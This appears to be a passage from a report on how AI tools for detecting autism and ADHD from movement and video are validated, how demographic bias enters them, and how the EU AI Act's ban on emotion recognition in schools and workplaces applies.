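Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured this effect by training classifiers on random noise, where an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy. When they used all the data, including the test data, to choose features and settings, accuracy was well above 50%, and it was still somewhat inflated with 1,000 samples. Choosing features this way inflated accuracy much more than choosing settings did. The bias disappeared when they set the test data aside first,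 or used nested cross-validation, which repeats every choice from scratch within each training portion.

Nested cross-validation tends to give less impressive results. *Applying Machine Learning to Kinematic and Eye Movement Features* describes an earlier pointing experiment with 46 people in which the same research group used this method and reached 71% accuracy, which they call modest compared with other movement studies of autism. As recently as March 2026, *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder assessment through objective measures* acknowledges that its final test used features the researchers had already selected, and that its results may therefore be optimistic.

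### Clear cases in studies and unclear cases in clinics

Carefully separating training and test data cannot correct for a study that recruited children unlike those the clinic sees. Such groups differ in case mix, meaning the range of conditions and severities they include. Most studies of autism and ADHD leave out the children who are hardest to classify. In a clinic, autistic children with subtle signs lower a system's sensitivity, and children with other difficulties lower its specificity.

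Wang, Luo and Wen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 26 studies of AI systems that use behaviour, video, brain waves and other data. They judged 23 to be at high risk of bias in how the researchers selected participants. Many of the test groups were about half autistic, such as 33 of 66 children or 136 of 272. Two early studies, which used examiners' records, had few non-autistic participants. In one of them, 789 of the 807 people were autistic, so the specificity was calculated from the 18 who were not, and a single error changes it by more than five percentage points.

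Performance usually falls when the comparison group is harder to distinguish from the autistic group, as it did for the CAMI imitation game and the tablet app SenseToKnow. In *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, Patel, Jerskey and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in a speech-based system. Its accuracy was 91% when it separated autistic from typically developing children, but 85% when the comparison group included children with speech and language delays. They also report that the specificity of home-video systems ranged from 58% to 97%, depending on the case mix and video quality. At 58%, a system would wrongly flag 42 of every 100 children who are not autistic.

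### Small samples and missing external validation

Vabalas and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism and found that larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, although more data should generally help a model to learn. The median study had 80 participants, and the correlation between accuracy and sample size (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.70. The correlation was similar, at −0.61, in the five studies that used motion tracking, but with so few studies it could be due to chance.

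Smaller studies may report better results because leaky testing affects small samples most. Selective publication could also contribute, since a small study with a poor result may never be published. More recent evidence for the pattern is less clear. Wang and colleagues found no significant tendency for smaller studies to report better results across all 26 studies, but a strong one among the 21 that remained after they removed overlapping datasets.

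Accuracy estimates from small test groups are also imprecise. The smallest group in the review by Wang and colleagues had 12 people, six of them autistic. Even if a system identified all six, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%.

External validation, which means testing a finished model on people from an independent dataset or population, addresses several of these problems but is still uncommon.

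| Review | Studies | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 26 on autism | 5 contributed externally validated results |
| Walle and Bargshady, October 2026 | Earlier review of ADHD prediction models | 7% externally validated, 67% at high risk of bias |
| Sun and colleagues, September 2025 | 38 on social behaviour in autism | 7 gave enough data to combine their results |

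The ADHD figures come from a review cited in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026), which itself reviews 25 studies. The last row refers to *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours* (Sun, McEwan and colleagues, 2025), which concentrated on faces and gaze. "High risk of bias" means that a study's design could have distorted the result, not that the result is wrong. According to *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, the lack of an external test can be enough on its own for this rating, so the two ADHD percentages partly overlap.

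The externally validated results that Wang and colleagues collected are not worse than the cross-validated ones. Their combined sensitivity was 94.0% and their specificity 85.6%, compared with 88.8% and 88.4% for cross-validation. But three of the five externally validated studies used clinical records or background information, so these results are little evidence that camera-based systems are accurate outside the study. The closest evidence is a meta-analysis of home-video systems, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which both sensitivity and specificity were lower in validation groups than in cross-validation.

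Several papers can also describe the same children. Two of the 26 studies tested movement in children from Shenzhen, one with a restricted motor task and the other with whole-body video. Each had 20 autistic participants, and Wang and colleagues think the groups probably overlap. Agreement between these papers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate groups. When Wang and colleagues kept only one study from each overlapping set, the systems' combined sensitivity fell from 90.8% to 87.0% and their specificity from 86.8% to 84.1%.

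### What a positive result means

Even a system that remains as sensitive and specific in use as it was in the study can produce mostly false alarms. Autism is uncommon in the general population, so wrongly flagging a small share of the many children without it can produce more positive results than correctly flagging a large share of the few who have it.

Wang and colleagues cite an American estimate that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds is autistic. Among 10,000 such children, about 323 would be autistic and 9,677 would not. A test with 80% sensitivity correctly flags 258 of the autistic children and misses 65. If its specificity is also 80%, it wrongly flags a fifth of the others, or 1,935 children. The test flags 2,193 children in all, of whom 258 are autistic, so the positive predictive value is about 12%. The general formula is:

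Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| 10,000 children tested | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 31 autistic, specificity 80% | 258 | 65 | 1,935 | 12% |
| 1 in 31 autistic, specificity 95% | 258 | 65 | 484 | 35% |
| Half autistic, specificity 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |

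Sensitivity is 80% in every row. The first and last rows describe the same test, but a flagged child probably isn't autistic in the first and probably is in the last. A study that recruits equal numbers of autistic and other children will therefore report a higher positive predictive value than any school could expect. The value falls further where autism is rarer, and would be about 4% at a prevalence of 1 in 100, the worldwide estimate that Wang and colleagues cite.

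At a value of 12%, a flagged child is still nearly four times as likely to be autistic as a child picked at random, and fewer than 1% of the children the test clears are autistic. The test could therefore be useful for deciding whom to assess, provided that parents hear that about one in eight flagged children is autistic instead of hearing that the test is 80% accurate.

The clinic's positive predictive value of 80% should be treated with caution because it assumes that specificity stays at 80% among children referred for their difficulties. If specificity fell to 60% because those children are harder to tell apart, the positive predictive value would be 67%. A larger share of children are autistic in a clinic than in a school, which makes a positive result more trustworthy, but the harder cases reduce that gain.

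### Where to set the threshold

The second row of the table describes a better test, because a developer who only raised the threshold on an existing test to reach 95% specificity would normally lose some sensitivity. Patel and colleagues describe a model, based on demographic information and developmental milestones, that identified 45% of autistic children at 95% specificity. Among the same 10,000 children, it would wrongly flag 484 and find only about 145 of the 323 autistic children, missing about 178.

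The records model would give false alarms to about 1,450 fewer families than the 80% test, but it would miss about 113 more autistic children. Choosing between them takes more than statistics, because the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

A false alarm can leave a family worried for months. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of American autism centres in which nearly two-thirds had waits of more than four months, and about 15% had waits of over a year or had closed their waiting lists.

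A child whose diagnosis is missed may also lose time, especially if the parents or doctor are reassured by the result and stop looking. Patel and colleagues cite research on 131 autistic children in which those diagnosed before the age of two and a half were three times as likely to improve substantially in core social symptoms. Children diagnosed early may differ in other ways, so the earlier diagnosis may not explain all of the improvement. The likely harm from a missed diagnosis is still serious enough that a screening programme shouldn't choose its threshold simply to keep referrals down.

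Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the test results. If they try many thresholds on the test children and report the best one, it will probably do less well on the next group because it was chosen to fit the first.

### Returning no result

A system can also use two thresholds instead of one and return no result for scores between them, which is called abstention. Abstention makes sense for a child who would not stay in view of the camera or whose score is close to the boundary, because a forced answer in these cases is not much better than a guess.

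Abstention can make the published accuracy misleading, however. If a system tests 1,000 children, gives an answer for 400 and is right about 360 of them, its developer could truthfully report 90% accuracy, though only 36% of the children tested received a correct answer. The children without a result are also likely to be the ambiguous ones, whose families had the most to gain from the test.

Wang and colleagues list a 14-site study of an autism device that 425 children completed, but its accuracy figures cover only 135 of them. Whatever the reason, figures for less than a third of the children cannot show how well the device would work for everyone who uses it.

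For the family, no result is usually better than a wrong one, but they have still used up an appointment and are no closer to an answer. If the clinic refers every child without a result, its waiting list may hardly shrink, but if it treats no result as a negative, it will miss autistic children without counting them as errors. Developers should therefore report how many children received no result, what the clinic did next for them, and how many of them were autistic.

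### What a sound test would look like

The current tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy is QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first define the ideal trial for their question, then assess the risk of bias in the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. They assess each accuracy figure separately. This helps because one paper can contain both a sound comparison and a weak one.

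A sound trial of a system meant to help autism clinics would be prospective, meaning that the researchers write the plan before they collect the data. They would invite every child referred to several clinics over a set period, in order of arrival. This prevents them from choosing clear cases, and using several clinics shows whether the system depends on one room, camera or team. Wang and colleagues also call for fixing the model and threshold in advance, so that nobody can adjust either after seeing the results.

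Every child, including those the system clears, would then have a full diagnostic assessment, because otherwise the study would not detect the cases the system missed. The clinicians making the diagnosis would not see the score, and the people running the software would not know the diagnosis. This arrangement, called a blinded reference standard, prevents a high score from influencing a clinician towards the diagnosis that would confirm it. The published results would include the full cross-tabulation for each clinic, failed recordings, and children who received no result.

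STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, extends the older STARD standard. It appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Readers can judge the design of a study that follows the guideline, but the design may still be poor.

Such a trial needs roughly 250 autistic children to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, and about as many non-autistic children to estimate specificity equally well. A group of clinics where half the referred children are autistic could reach both numbers with about 500 referrals. A trial of screening in the general population would need nearly 8,000 children to include 250 who are autistic, and every child would need a diagnostic assessment. The cost of those assessments helps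 explain why researchers so often recruit children who already have a diagnosis.

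## Demographic bias

A system can be accurate overall and still work poorly for one group of children. Suppose a test detects 90% of autistic boys but only 50% of autistic girls. If boys make up four-fifths of the autistic children in the study, the published sensitivity will be 82%, and a girl's parents could not tell from that figure that the test misses half of autistic girls.

Four things can cause such a gap. Pose estimation may track some bodies less accurately, clinicians may have failed to diagnose some children, adults who label emotions may misread some children, and researchers may have recruited too few people from some groups.

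### Bodies that software tracks less well

The evidence on skin tone is thin. LaChance, Thong and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study in Fairness Evaluation*, tested three pose estimators on photographs from COCO, a collection that developers often use to train such software. They judged 600 of the people to be lighter-skinned and 57 darker-skinned. On a 100-point scale of how well the estimated joints matched the true ones, OpenPose scored 79.3 for lighter-skinned people and 78.7 for darker-skinned people. MoveNet scored 77.1 and 77.4, and PoseNet 56.8 and 47.0. The researchers then repeatedly drew 57 lighter-skinned people at random to compare with the 57 darker-skinned people. For OpenPose and MoveNet, which group scored higher could depend on which photographs were drawn.

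Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, built a more varied test from 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Across eight vision tasks, including pose estimation, models more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied with the model and the task. When the task was detecting whether a person was present, the difference by skin tone disappeared in photographs that showed most of the body, so posture and hidden limbs may explain some of these gaps. All the participants were adults, which limits what the results show about children.

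*The Concurrent Validity and Test–Retest Reliability of a Smartphone-Based Markerless System* notes that darker-skinned participants tended to blend into the laboratory's background, which could affect tracking, but the researchers did not measure the effect.

Ordinary loose clothing seems to have little effect on the accuracy of gait analysis. Augustine, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *The inter-trial and inter-session reliability of Theia3D-derived markerless gait analysis*, filmed 22 healthy adults with eight cameras and found that joint angles differed by less than 2° on average between tight and loose clothes. Long garments can cause larger errors. In *Development of a Robust, Simple, and Affordable Human Gait Analysis System*, the hip error was 11.4° for people in a saree or dhoti and 6.0° for people in conventional clothes, although the knee and ankle errors were no larger. The researchers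 compared the angles with typical values for walking rather than the wearers' own true angles, so some of the measured error may be real variation. *Absolute Reliability of Gait Parameters Acquired With Markerless Motion Capture* reports that calf- or ankle-length skirts prevented the system from modelling the pelvis and legs. A school that screened pupils by their walk might therefore get no result for girls who wear long skirts for religious reasons.

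Evidence on body shape is even scarcer. Xiang and colleagues collected participants' height and weight but released only summaries to protect privacy, so other researchers cannot use the photographs to check whether errors vary with body size.

Age is a clearer concern because developers train most pose estimators on adults. In *Synthetic-Child*, Zeng (2026) tested one on about 300 images of children. It scored 58.7 out of 100, and 71.2 after further training on artificial images of children at desks. Some of the gain may come from training on people at desks rather than on children. In the COCO photographs, OpenPose did no worse on people aged 18 or under than on adults, but the younger group mixes small children with teenagers. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that accuracy typically falls for infants, partly because they take positions that adults rarely do,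 such as folding their legs over their chest.

*WheelPose* (2024) reports that existing pose estimators perform poorly on wheelchair users, who rarely appear in training data, and that training them further on simulated wheelchair users helped. In *SAFER-Activities* (2026), wheelchair users' knees, ankles and heads were the hardest body parts to locate, probably because they were partly hidden when the person was not facing the camera.

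An unusual gait can also cause an error that is harder to notice. Wishaupt, Schallig and colleagues (2024), in *The applicability of markerless motion capture for clinical gait analysis in children*, recorded 30 children with cerebral palsy and 15 typically developing children with video software and reflective markers at the same time. The software tracked knee bending well, but among the children with cerebral palsy it showed much less variation than the markers did in pelvic tilt (a standard deviation of 3.5° rather than 8.6°) and hip rotation (4.1° rather than 13.2°). Markers can slip or be misplaced, which would exaggerate the variation, but the software probably still made some children look more typical than they were. This could hide the difference a clinician is looking for. The review *Biomechanics of Human Motion and Its Clinical Applications* describes larger discrepancies in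 patients with foot deformities, braces or walking aids.

### Children whom clinicians missed

Better cameras would not correct biased diagnoses. Loomes, Hull and Mandy (2017) combined 54 studies in *What Is the Male-to-Female Ratio in Autism Spectrum Disorder?* The ratio of autistic boys to autistic girls was about 4.6 to 1 in studies that relied on existing diagnoses and about 3.3 to 1 in studies that looked for autism in the whole population. Autism may really be more common in boys, but the difference between the ratios suggests that clinicians also miss girls.

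When clinicians miss autism in girls, their errors distort the data used to train a classifier. The girls labelled autistic will mostly be those whose signs were obvious to clinicians, and some of the girls labelled non-autistic will be autistic. The classifier then learns to label girls with subtler signs as non-autistic.

Delayed diagnosis has a similar effect. *Timing of the Diagnosis of Autism in African American Children* (Constantino et al., 2020) reports that 584 Black autistic children in the United States were diagnosed, on average, at about five years and five months, three and a half years after their parents first became concerned. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna et al., 2026) cites research in which screening toddlers already receiving developmental support identified more autistic children, especially in minority families.

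The direction of this bias can change over time. Recorded autism in the United States used to be more common among White children, but in its 2022 data on eight-year-olds, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found a rate of 36.6 per 1,000 among Black children and 27.7 among White children, so labels from 2005 and 2022 contain different errors. Clinicians may still be missing Black autistic children who do not have an intellectual disability. Among the autistic children with a recorded cognitive assessment in the 2022 data, 53% of Black children had an intellectual disability, compared with 33% of White children.

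Remote assessment does not necessarily worsen demographic bias. *Use of a Novel Tele-Assessment Tool for the Identification of Autism* covered 116 children and found no detectable difference by minority background or family income in the chance that a clinician reached a conclusion by video. This result reflects how certain the clinicians were and does not show whether their conclusions were correct.

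### Adults who see anger that is not there

Halberstadt, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces*, showed 178 prospective teachers in the United States short clips of children, each expressing a known emotion such as happiness, fear or sadness. The participants mistook other emotions for anger more often when the child was Black than when the child was White, for both boys and girls.

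The experiment used faces, so it does not show how large the bias would be for a walk or a gesture. But it is directly relevant to emotion datasets labeled by onlookers' votes. If most raters see a worried Black child as angry, the label becomes "angry", and a system that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. Adding more raters with the same bias would only make the wrong label look more certain.

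Hiding the face, as Randhavane and colleagues did, removes some cues but can leave skin, hair and clothing visible to the raters. Skeleton sequences remove these cues from the system's input, but the raters have already chosen the labels by then. The system could still learn the raters' bias if demographic groups tend to move differently. Researchers could measure this bias by animating one recorded walk on figures with different skin tones and asking a separate group of raters to label each figure. Any consistent difference in the labels would have to come from the figure's appearance, because the movement would be identical.

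### Who is in the data

Xiang and colleagues cite estimates that 48% of COCO's images come from North America, 34% from Europe and 3% from Africa. The photographs that LaChance and colleagues could label showed about twice as many males as females, and only 17 of the 657 showed darker-skinned females.

Clinical research has a similar imbalance. Arslan and Gül (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, found 16 studies of AI screening tools from eight countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes a review of 41 studies of video-assisted autism assessment in which most of the evidence came from the United States. A behaviour that is typical in one place, such as avoiding an unfamiliar adult's gaze, could count as a sign of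 autism in another.

Sex can also be confounded with diagnosis in a study's sample. In Anderson and colleagues' research on toddler gait, 74% of the autistic children were boys, compared with 47% of the typically developing children. Anderson and colleagues did not try to classify the children, but a classifier trained on such a sample could use any difference between boys' and girls' walking as a sign of autism. It would then tend to miss autistic girls and flag non-autistic boys.

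Researchers often exclude children with other disabilities to make a comparison cleaner. Santra and colleagues, for example, excluded children with intellectual disability when they tested the imitation game CAMI. This is reasonable when studying a mechanism, but it means the evidence doesn't cover those children.

### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect labels, people can disagree about what makes a test fair. One criterion is equal sensitivity, which means that the test detects the same share of autistic children in each group. Another is equal specificity, which means that the same share of non-autistic children test negative in each group. A third is that a given score means the same thing in every group, so if 60% of boys who score 0.7 are autistic, 60% of girls who score 0.7 are too. For a test with only positive or negative results, this third criterion includes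 equal positive predictive value, which is the share of children testing positive who are autistic.

These measures conflict when recorded prevalence differs between groups. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 boys, of whom 200 have an autism diagnosis, and 1,000 girls, of whom 100 do. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both groups.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a diagnosis | 200 | 100 |
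| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The test meets the first two measures, but a girl who tests positive is less likely to be autistic than a boy who does. For 67% of girls' positive results to be correct, with 80 autistic girls still found, the developer would have to cut the false alarms from 90 to 40. Specificity would then be about 96% for girls and 90% for boys. Raising the girls' threshold to do this would probably also cause the test to miss more autistic girls. The test can meet all three measures only if prevalence is the same in both groups or there are no false alarms.

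Someone therefore has to decide which inequality does more harm. If a screening test leads only to an assessment, there is a strong case for equal sensitivity, because a child whom the test misses may go without help for years. If a clinician relies on the score itself, it matters more that the same score means the same thing for every group, since the clinician would otherwise need to interpret 0.7 differently for a boy and a girl.

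### A fairness test on 639 toddlers

A study published by Kaat and colleagues in August 2026 shows how hard these measures are to apply. It included 639 toddlers in Illinois who already received early intervention, state-supported help for developmental delays. The children were about two and a half years old on average, and 30% were girls. An expert team reviewed video and questionnaires and diagnosed 80% of the children with autism.

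The algorithm used an interview with a caregiver, checklists from caregivers and therapists, and clinicians' ratings of the child during a video call. It did not analyse movement automatically. One of the clinicians' ratings covered unusual body movements, but it had a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.90 for speech and sounds directed at other people, which was rated on the same three-point scale. The study is therefore evidence about fairness in autism algorithms, but not about whether camera-based movement analysis is fair across groups.

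Kaat and colleagues built the algorithm on 426 of the toddlers and tested it on the other 213, where it had 90% sensitivity and 84% specificity. They then applied five fairness measures, including the difference in accuracy between groups and equalized odds, which is the larger of the between-group gaps in sensitivity and specificity. They wanted both measures to be below 10 percentage points.

| Groups compared | Accuracy gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
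|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 7.6 | 25.0 |
| Black and White children | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Children of other races and White children | 14.3 | 17.7 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic children | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| With and without earlier parental concern | 2.2 | 16.4 |
| With and without cognitive delay | 17.6 | 20.0 |

The researchers used two more measures to compare how often positive and negative results were correct in each group. They define these measures as ratios for which higher is better, but the published values, such as 0.063 for sex, make sense only as differences between groups. They conclude that positive results were about equally trustworthy across most groups, but that negative results usually differed in trustworthiness. The fifth measure, the balance of false alarms and missed cases, differed between groups in every comparison except Hispanic ethnicity.

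False alarms were more common among boys, White children and children without cognitive delay. Kaat and colleagues suggest that this may point to underdiagnosis in the less advantaged groups. The evidence of underdiagnosis in girls is weak. The algorithm gave no false alarms among them, but that does not mean it missed more cases, and the researchers report that missed cases were more common among boys.

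The 25-point gap in specificity between girls and boys is also very uncertain. The 213 test children included at most 41 who were not autistic, perhaps a dozen of them girls. Even with no false alarms among 12 girls, the true specificity for girls could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 100%, so the algorithm might be just as specific for boys as for girls.

The researchers also applied the fairness measures to the original interview and observation scales and found broadly similar inequalities, although those scales tended to overdiagnose. They conclude that the algorithm reproduced existing biases instead of creating new ones. That is plausible, but all these comparisons treat the expert team's diagnosis as correct, so none of the five measures would show whether the experts had missed girls with the condition.

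### Subgroup results for movement-based tools

Among the 16 tools that Arslan and Gül reviewed, only the tablet app SenseToKnow was reported to have stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. A system that detects repetitive movements in video and another that uses movement sensors on infants had no reported results by demographic group. A home-video system in the review had a sample with more than two boys for every girl, and its developers acknowledged that it might not work as well for girls.

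SenseToKnow's result is encouraging, but its main trial included only 49 autistic toddlers. If a subgroup included 12 of them and the app detected 10, its sensitivity for that subgroup would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 98%. A finding of "stable accuracy" in groups this small cannot rule out a difference large enough to matter to families. Splitting the children by both sex and race would leave even fewer in each group.

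### Would objective measurement reduce bias?

Developers can reasonably argue that camera-based screening could reduce human bias, because the software counts hand flaps by the same rule for every child, regardless of what a doctor expects of girls. Arslan and Gül describe this as a central promise of AI screening.

Critics reply that the software learns what a movement means from human diagnoses, so it will repeat clinicians' mistakes consistently and on a larger scale. Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages. The software may count movements fairly but use an unfair rule to turn the count into a label of "autism." The count also needs checking, given the problems with long skirts and wheelchairs.

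The usual fairness measures cannot settle the dispute, and can even give the wrong test a better score. Suppose that, of the 1,000 girls in the earlier example, 50 more are autistic but have no diagnosis. One test reproduces clinicians' diagnoses and rarely flags these girls, while another flags them as often as it flags the diagnosed girls.

| | Test that copies clinicians | Test that finds missed girls |
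|---|---|---|
| Flagged among 100 diagnosed girls | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged among 50 missed girls | 5 | 40 |
| Flagged among 850 non-autistic girls | 85 | 85 |
| Specificity judged by existing diagnoses | 90% | 86% |
| True sensitivity for autistic girls | 57% | 80% |

Measured against existing diagnoses, the first test appears to work equally well for girls and boys, while the second appears worse because its 40 correct detections of undiagnosed girls count as false alarms. If a developer raised the girls' threshold to remove these detections, the second test, which is actually the better one, would miss more girls who have the condition.

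The critics have the stronger position on present evidence, because developers usually train and check their systems against existing diagnoses and have not shown that the systems find children whom clinicians miss. This lack of evidence does not prove that the systems miss those children too. If missed girls move much like diagnosed girls and differ mainly in how they talk and socialise, a movement score might well detect them.

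Reassessing the children on whom the software and clinicians disagree would help show which is right. Researchers would need to recruit from schools or routine check-ups, because many undiagnosed autistic girls never reach an autism clinic. Experts who do not know the software's score would assess every child, or at least every child the software flags and a random sample of those it clears. Some experts could work from written records with the child's name, sex and race removed, to show whether knowing these details changes the diagnosis. Following the children for several years would show which of them later needed support.

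The developers' claim would gain support if the experts confirmed autism in many of the girls whom only the software had flagged. The critics would be right if the software had also cleared most of the autistic girls whom clinicians missed. The study would need roughly 250 autistic girls and as many autistic boys to measure sensitivity precisely in each group.

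## Emotion recognition and medical purpose in law

European Union law classifies these systems mainly by what they infer, where people use them and what the seller claims about them. It forbids a school to use software that infers sadness from video of a pupil walking, but that ban probably doesn't apply to software that infers autism from the same video. Accuracy matters less for this classification, but it becomes important once a product counts as high-risk or as a medical device.

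The main legislation is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most other software alone. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. That ban is in Article 5(1)(f) and has applied since 2 February 2025. A large company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

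The Article is one sentence long and leaves many questions unanswered. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official interpretation, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Article means.

### What counts as inferring an emotion

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it, so it binds schools as well as the companies that supply the software. It does not stop laboratory research, because the Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science.

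The Commission distinguishes between identifying an emotion and inferring one. A system identifies an emotion when it matches a face or voice to a pattern already programmed in as "anger". It infers an emotion when it works it out by further processing, for example with a model trained on labelled examples, as most movement classifiers do. The Article mentions only inferring, but the Commission reads it as covering both.

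Merely observing an expression or gesture is allowed. In the Commission's examples, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but software performs emotion recognition if it concludes that someone is happy, or infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. By the same reasoning, a program could count how often a pupil gets out of a chair, but the ban would apply if it reported that the pupil was frustrated.

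A count that a teacher then interprets is harder to classify. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that classification depends on how an institution relies on a system in practice, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. On that view, a restlessness chart that helps teachers spot unhappy pupils could fall under the ban even if it never displayed the word "unhappy". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises a related uncertainty about products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports how the speakers feel.

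### Moods, intentions and physical states

The Commission says "emotion" should be read broadly. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give examples such as happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment and amusement, but other emotions also count. A supplier cannot avoid the ban by calling the output an attitude, because the Commission treats identifying an angry attitude as emotion recognition.

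Physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, so software may warn a pilot or driver who is getting tired. The Commission adds that identifying whether a person is sick falls outside it too.

This distinction is difficult to apply to gait because a tired teenager and a sad one may both walk slowly. A supplier could train a model on walks that raters had labelled "sad", rename the output "low energy" and sell the model to schools as a fatigue detector. The Commission's position on attitudes suggests that regulators would judge the system by what the model had learned rather than by its new name, but the guidelines do not discuss such a case.

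The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the Act does not distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves it unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. The European Commission's later *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offers some support for including it, giving a smart watch "mood monitor" as an example of emotion recognition. The watch uses signals such as voice and heart rate to tell wearers whether they are sad, curious, happy or bored. Those labels are ordinary emotions, however, so the example does not settle how the law would treat a system that reported only "low mood over the past two weeks".

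The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission nevertheless extends the ban to intentions, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025). The Dutch data protection authority reads the Article the same way.

The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the ban covers intentions. It gives the examples of software that detects an intention to drop out of school, or suicidal intentions, which would be banned only on the wider reading. Kupiec favours that reading, partly on the mistaken ground that the Article names intentions. The text supports the narrower reading, and a court may hesitate to extend a ban that carries such large fines. The dispute matters less when a system predicts violence by first detecting anger, because the ban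 would apply to the first step anyway.

### Posture and gait as biometric data

The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes the way a person walks, and it gives body posture, movement and typing style as examples of data that bring a system within the ban. Article 5(1)(f) therefore prohibits a school from using software to infer pupils' feelings from how they sit, but not from their essays, because written text is not biometric data.

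The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly, covering only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A skeleton sequence that a program uses only to label a walk "sad" might not meet that test.

In a footnote to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission concludes that the AI Act and the GDPR each keep their own definition of biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission has overlooked recital 14 of the AI Act, which calls for interpreting the term in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's identification test, many emotion systems would escape the ban because they don't identify anyone. Developers of skeleton-based systems would gain the most, since they already promote skeletons as anonymous. The argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the legislators left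 the identification requirement out of the AI Act's definition, and adding it back would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

The GDPR restricts psychological inference even where this definition does not apply. A score that a school attaches to a particular pupil is personal data, and a score for autism or depression is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data.

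### Schools and the medical exception

The Commission reads "education institutions" broadly, to cover public and private institutions, pupils of any age, online teaching and admissions tests. Kupiec also includes nurseries. A school may not make its students use a language-learning app that infers emotions, but someone may choose to use the same app at home. An examiner may track students' eyes to detect cheating, but not to detect anxiety. Drama students may practise with emotion recognition if the results cannot affect their marks.

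The ban does not apply outside schools and workplaces. A shop may analyse its customers' emotions, and a doctor may use emotion recognition while examining a patient, although both systems would count as high-risk.

The exception for medical reasons is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being or measuring pupils' motivation or satisfaction with their lessons. The Commission does allow emotion recognition that assists autistic students, for instance by helping them understand what classmates feel.

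Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, limited in time and in the number of people it covers, and less intrusive than any workable alternative. The school may not reuse the data for other purposes. The safety exception has similar limits and covers only the protection of life and health, so a school could not rely on it to prevent theft.

The Commission states that a system for detecting burnout or depression in a workplace or school would remain banned, which is puzzling because depression is a medical diagnosis. Kupiec, by contrast, takes the medical exception to include prevention, diagnosis and treatment for the person concerned. The Commission gives its example straight after ruling out general stress monitoring, so it may mean routine monitoring of everyone in a building. The guidelines leave it unclear whether a school doctor could use a CE-marked depression test on one pupil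 who had asked for help. The case for allowing that is fairly strong, since the doctor could use the same test in a clinic.

A CE mark is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices assess their own products. For higher-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence, but its approval covers only the use the manufacturer describes.

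### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons for the ban. The first is serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may express the same emotion differently at different times. The second is the imbalance of power between schools and pupils, or employers and workers, which makes intrusive monitoring hard to resist.

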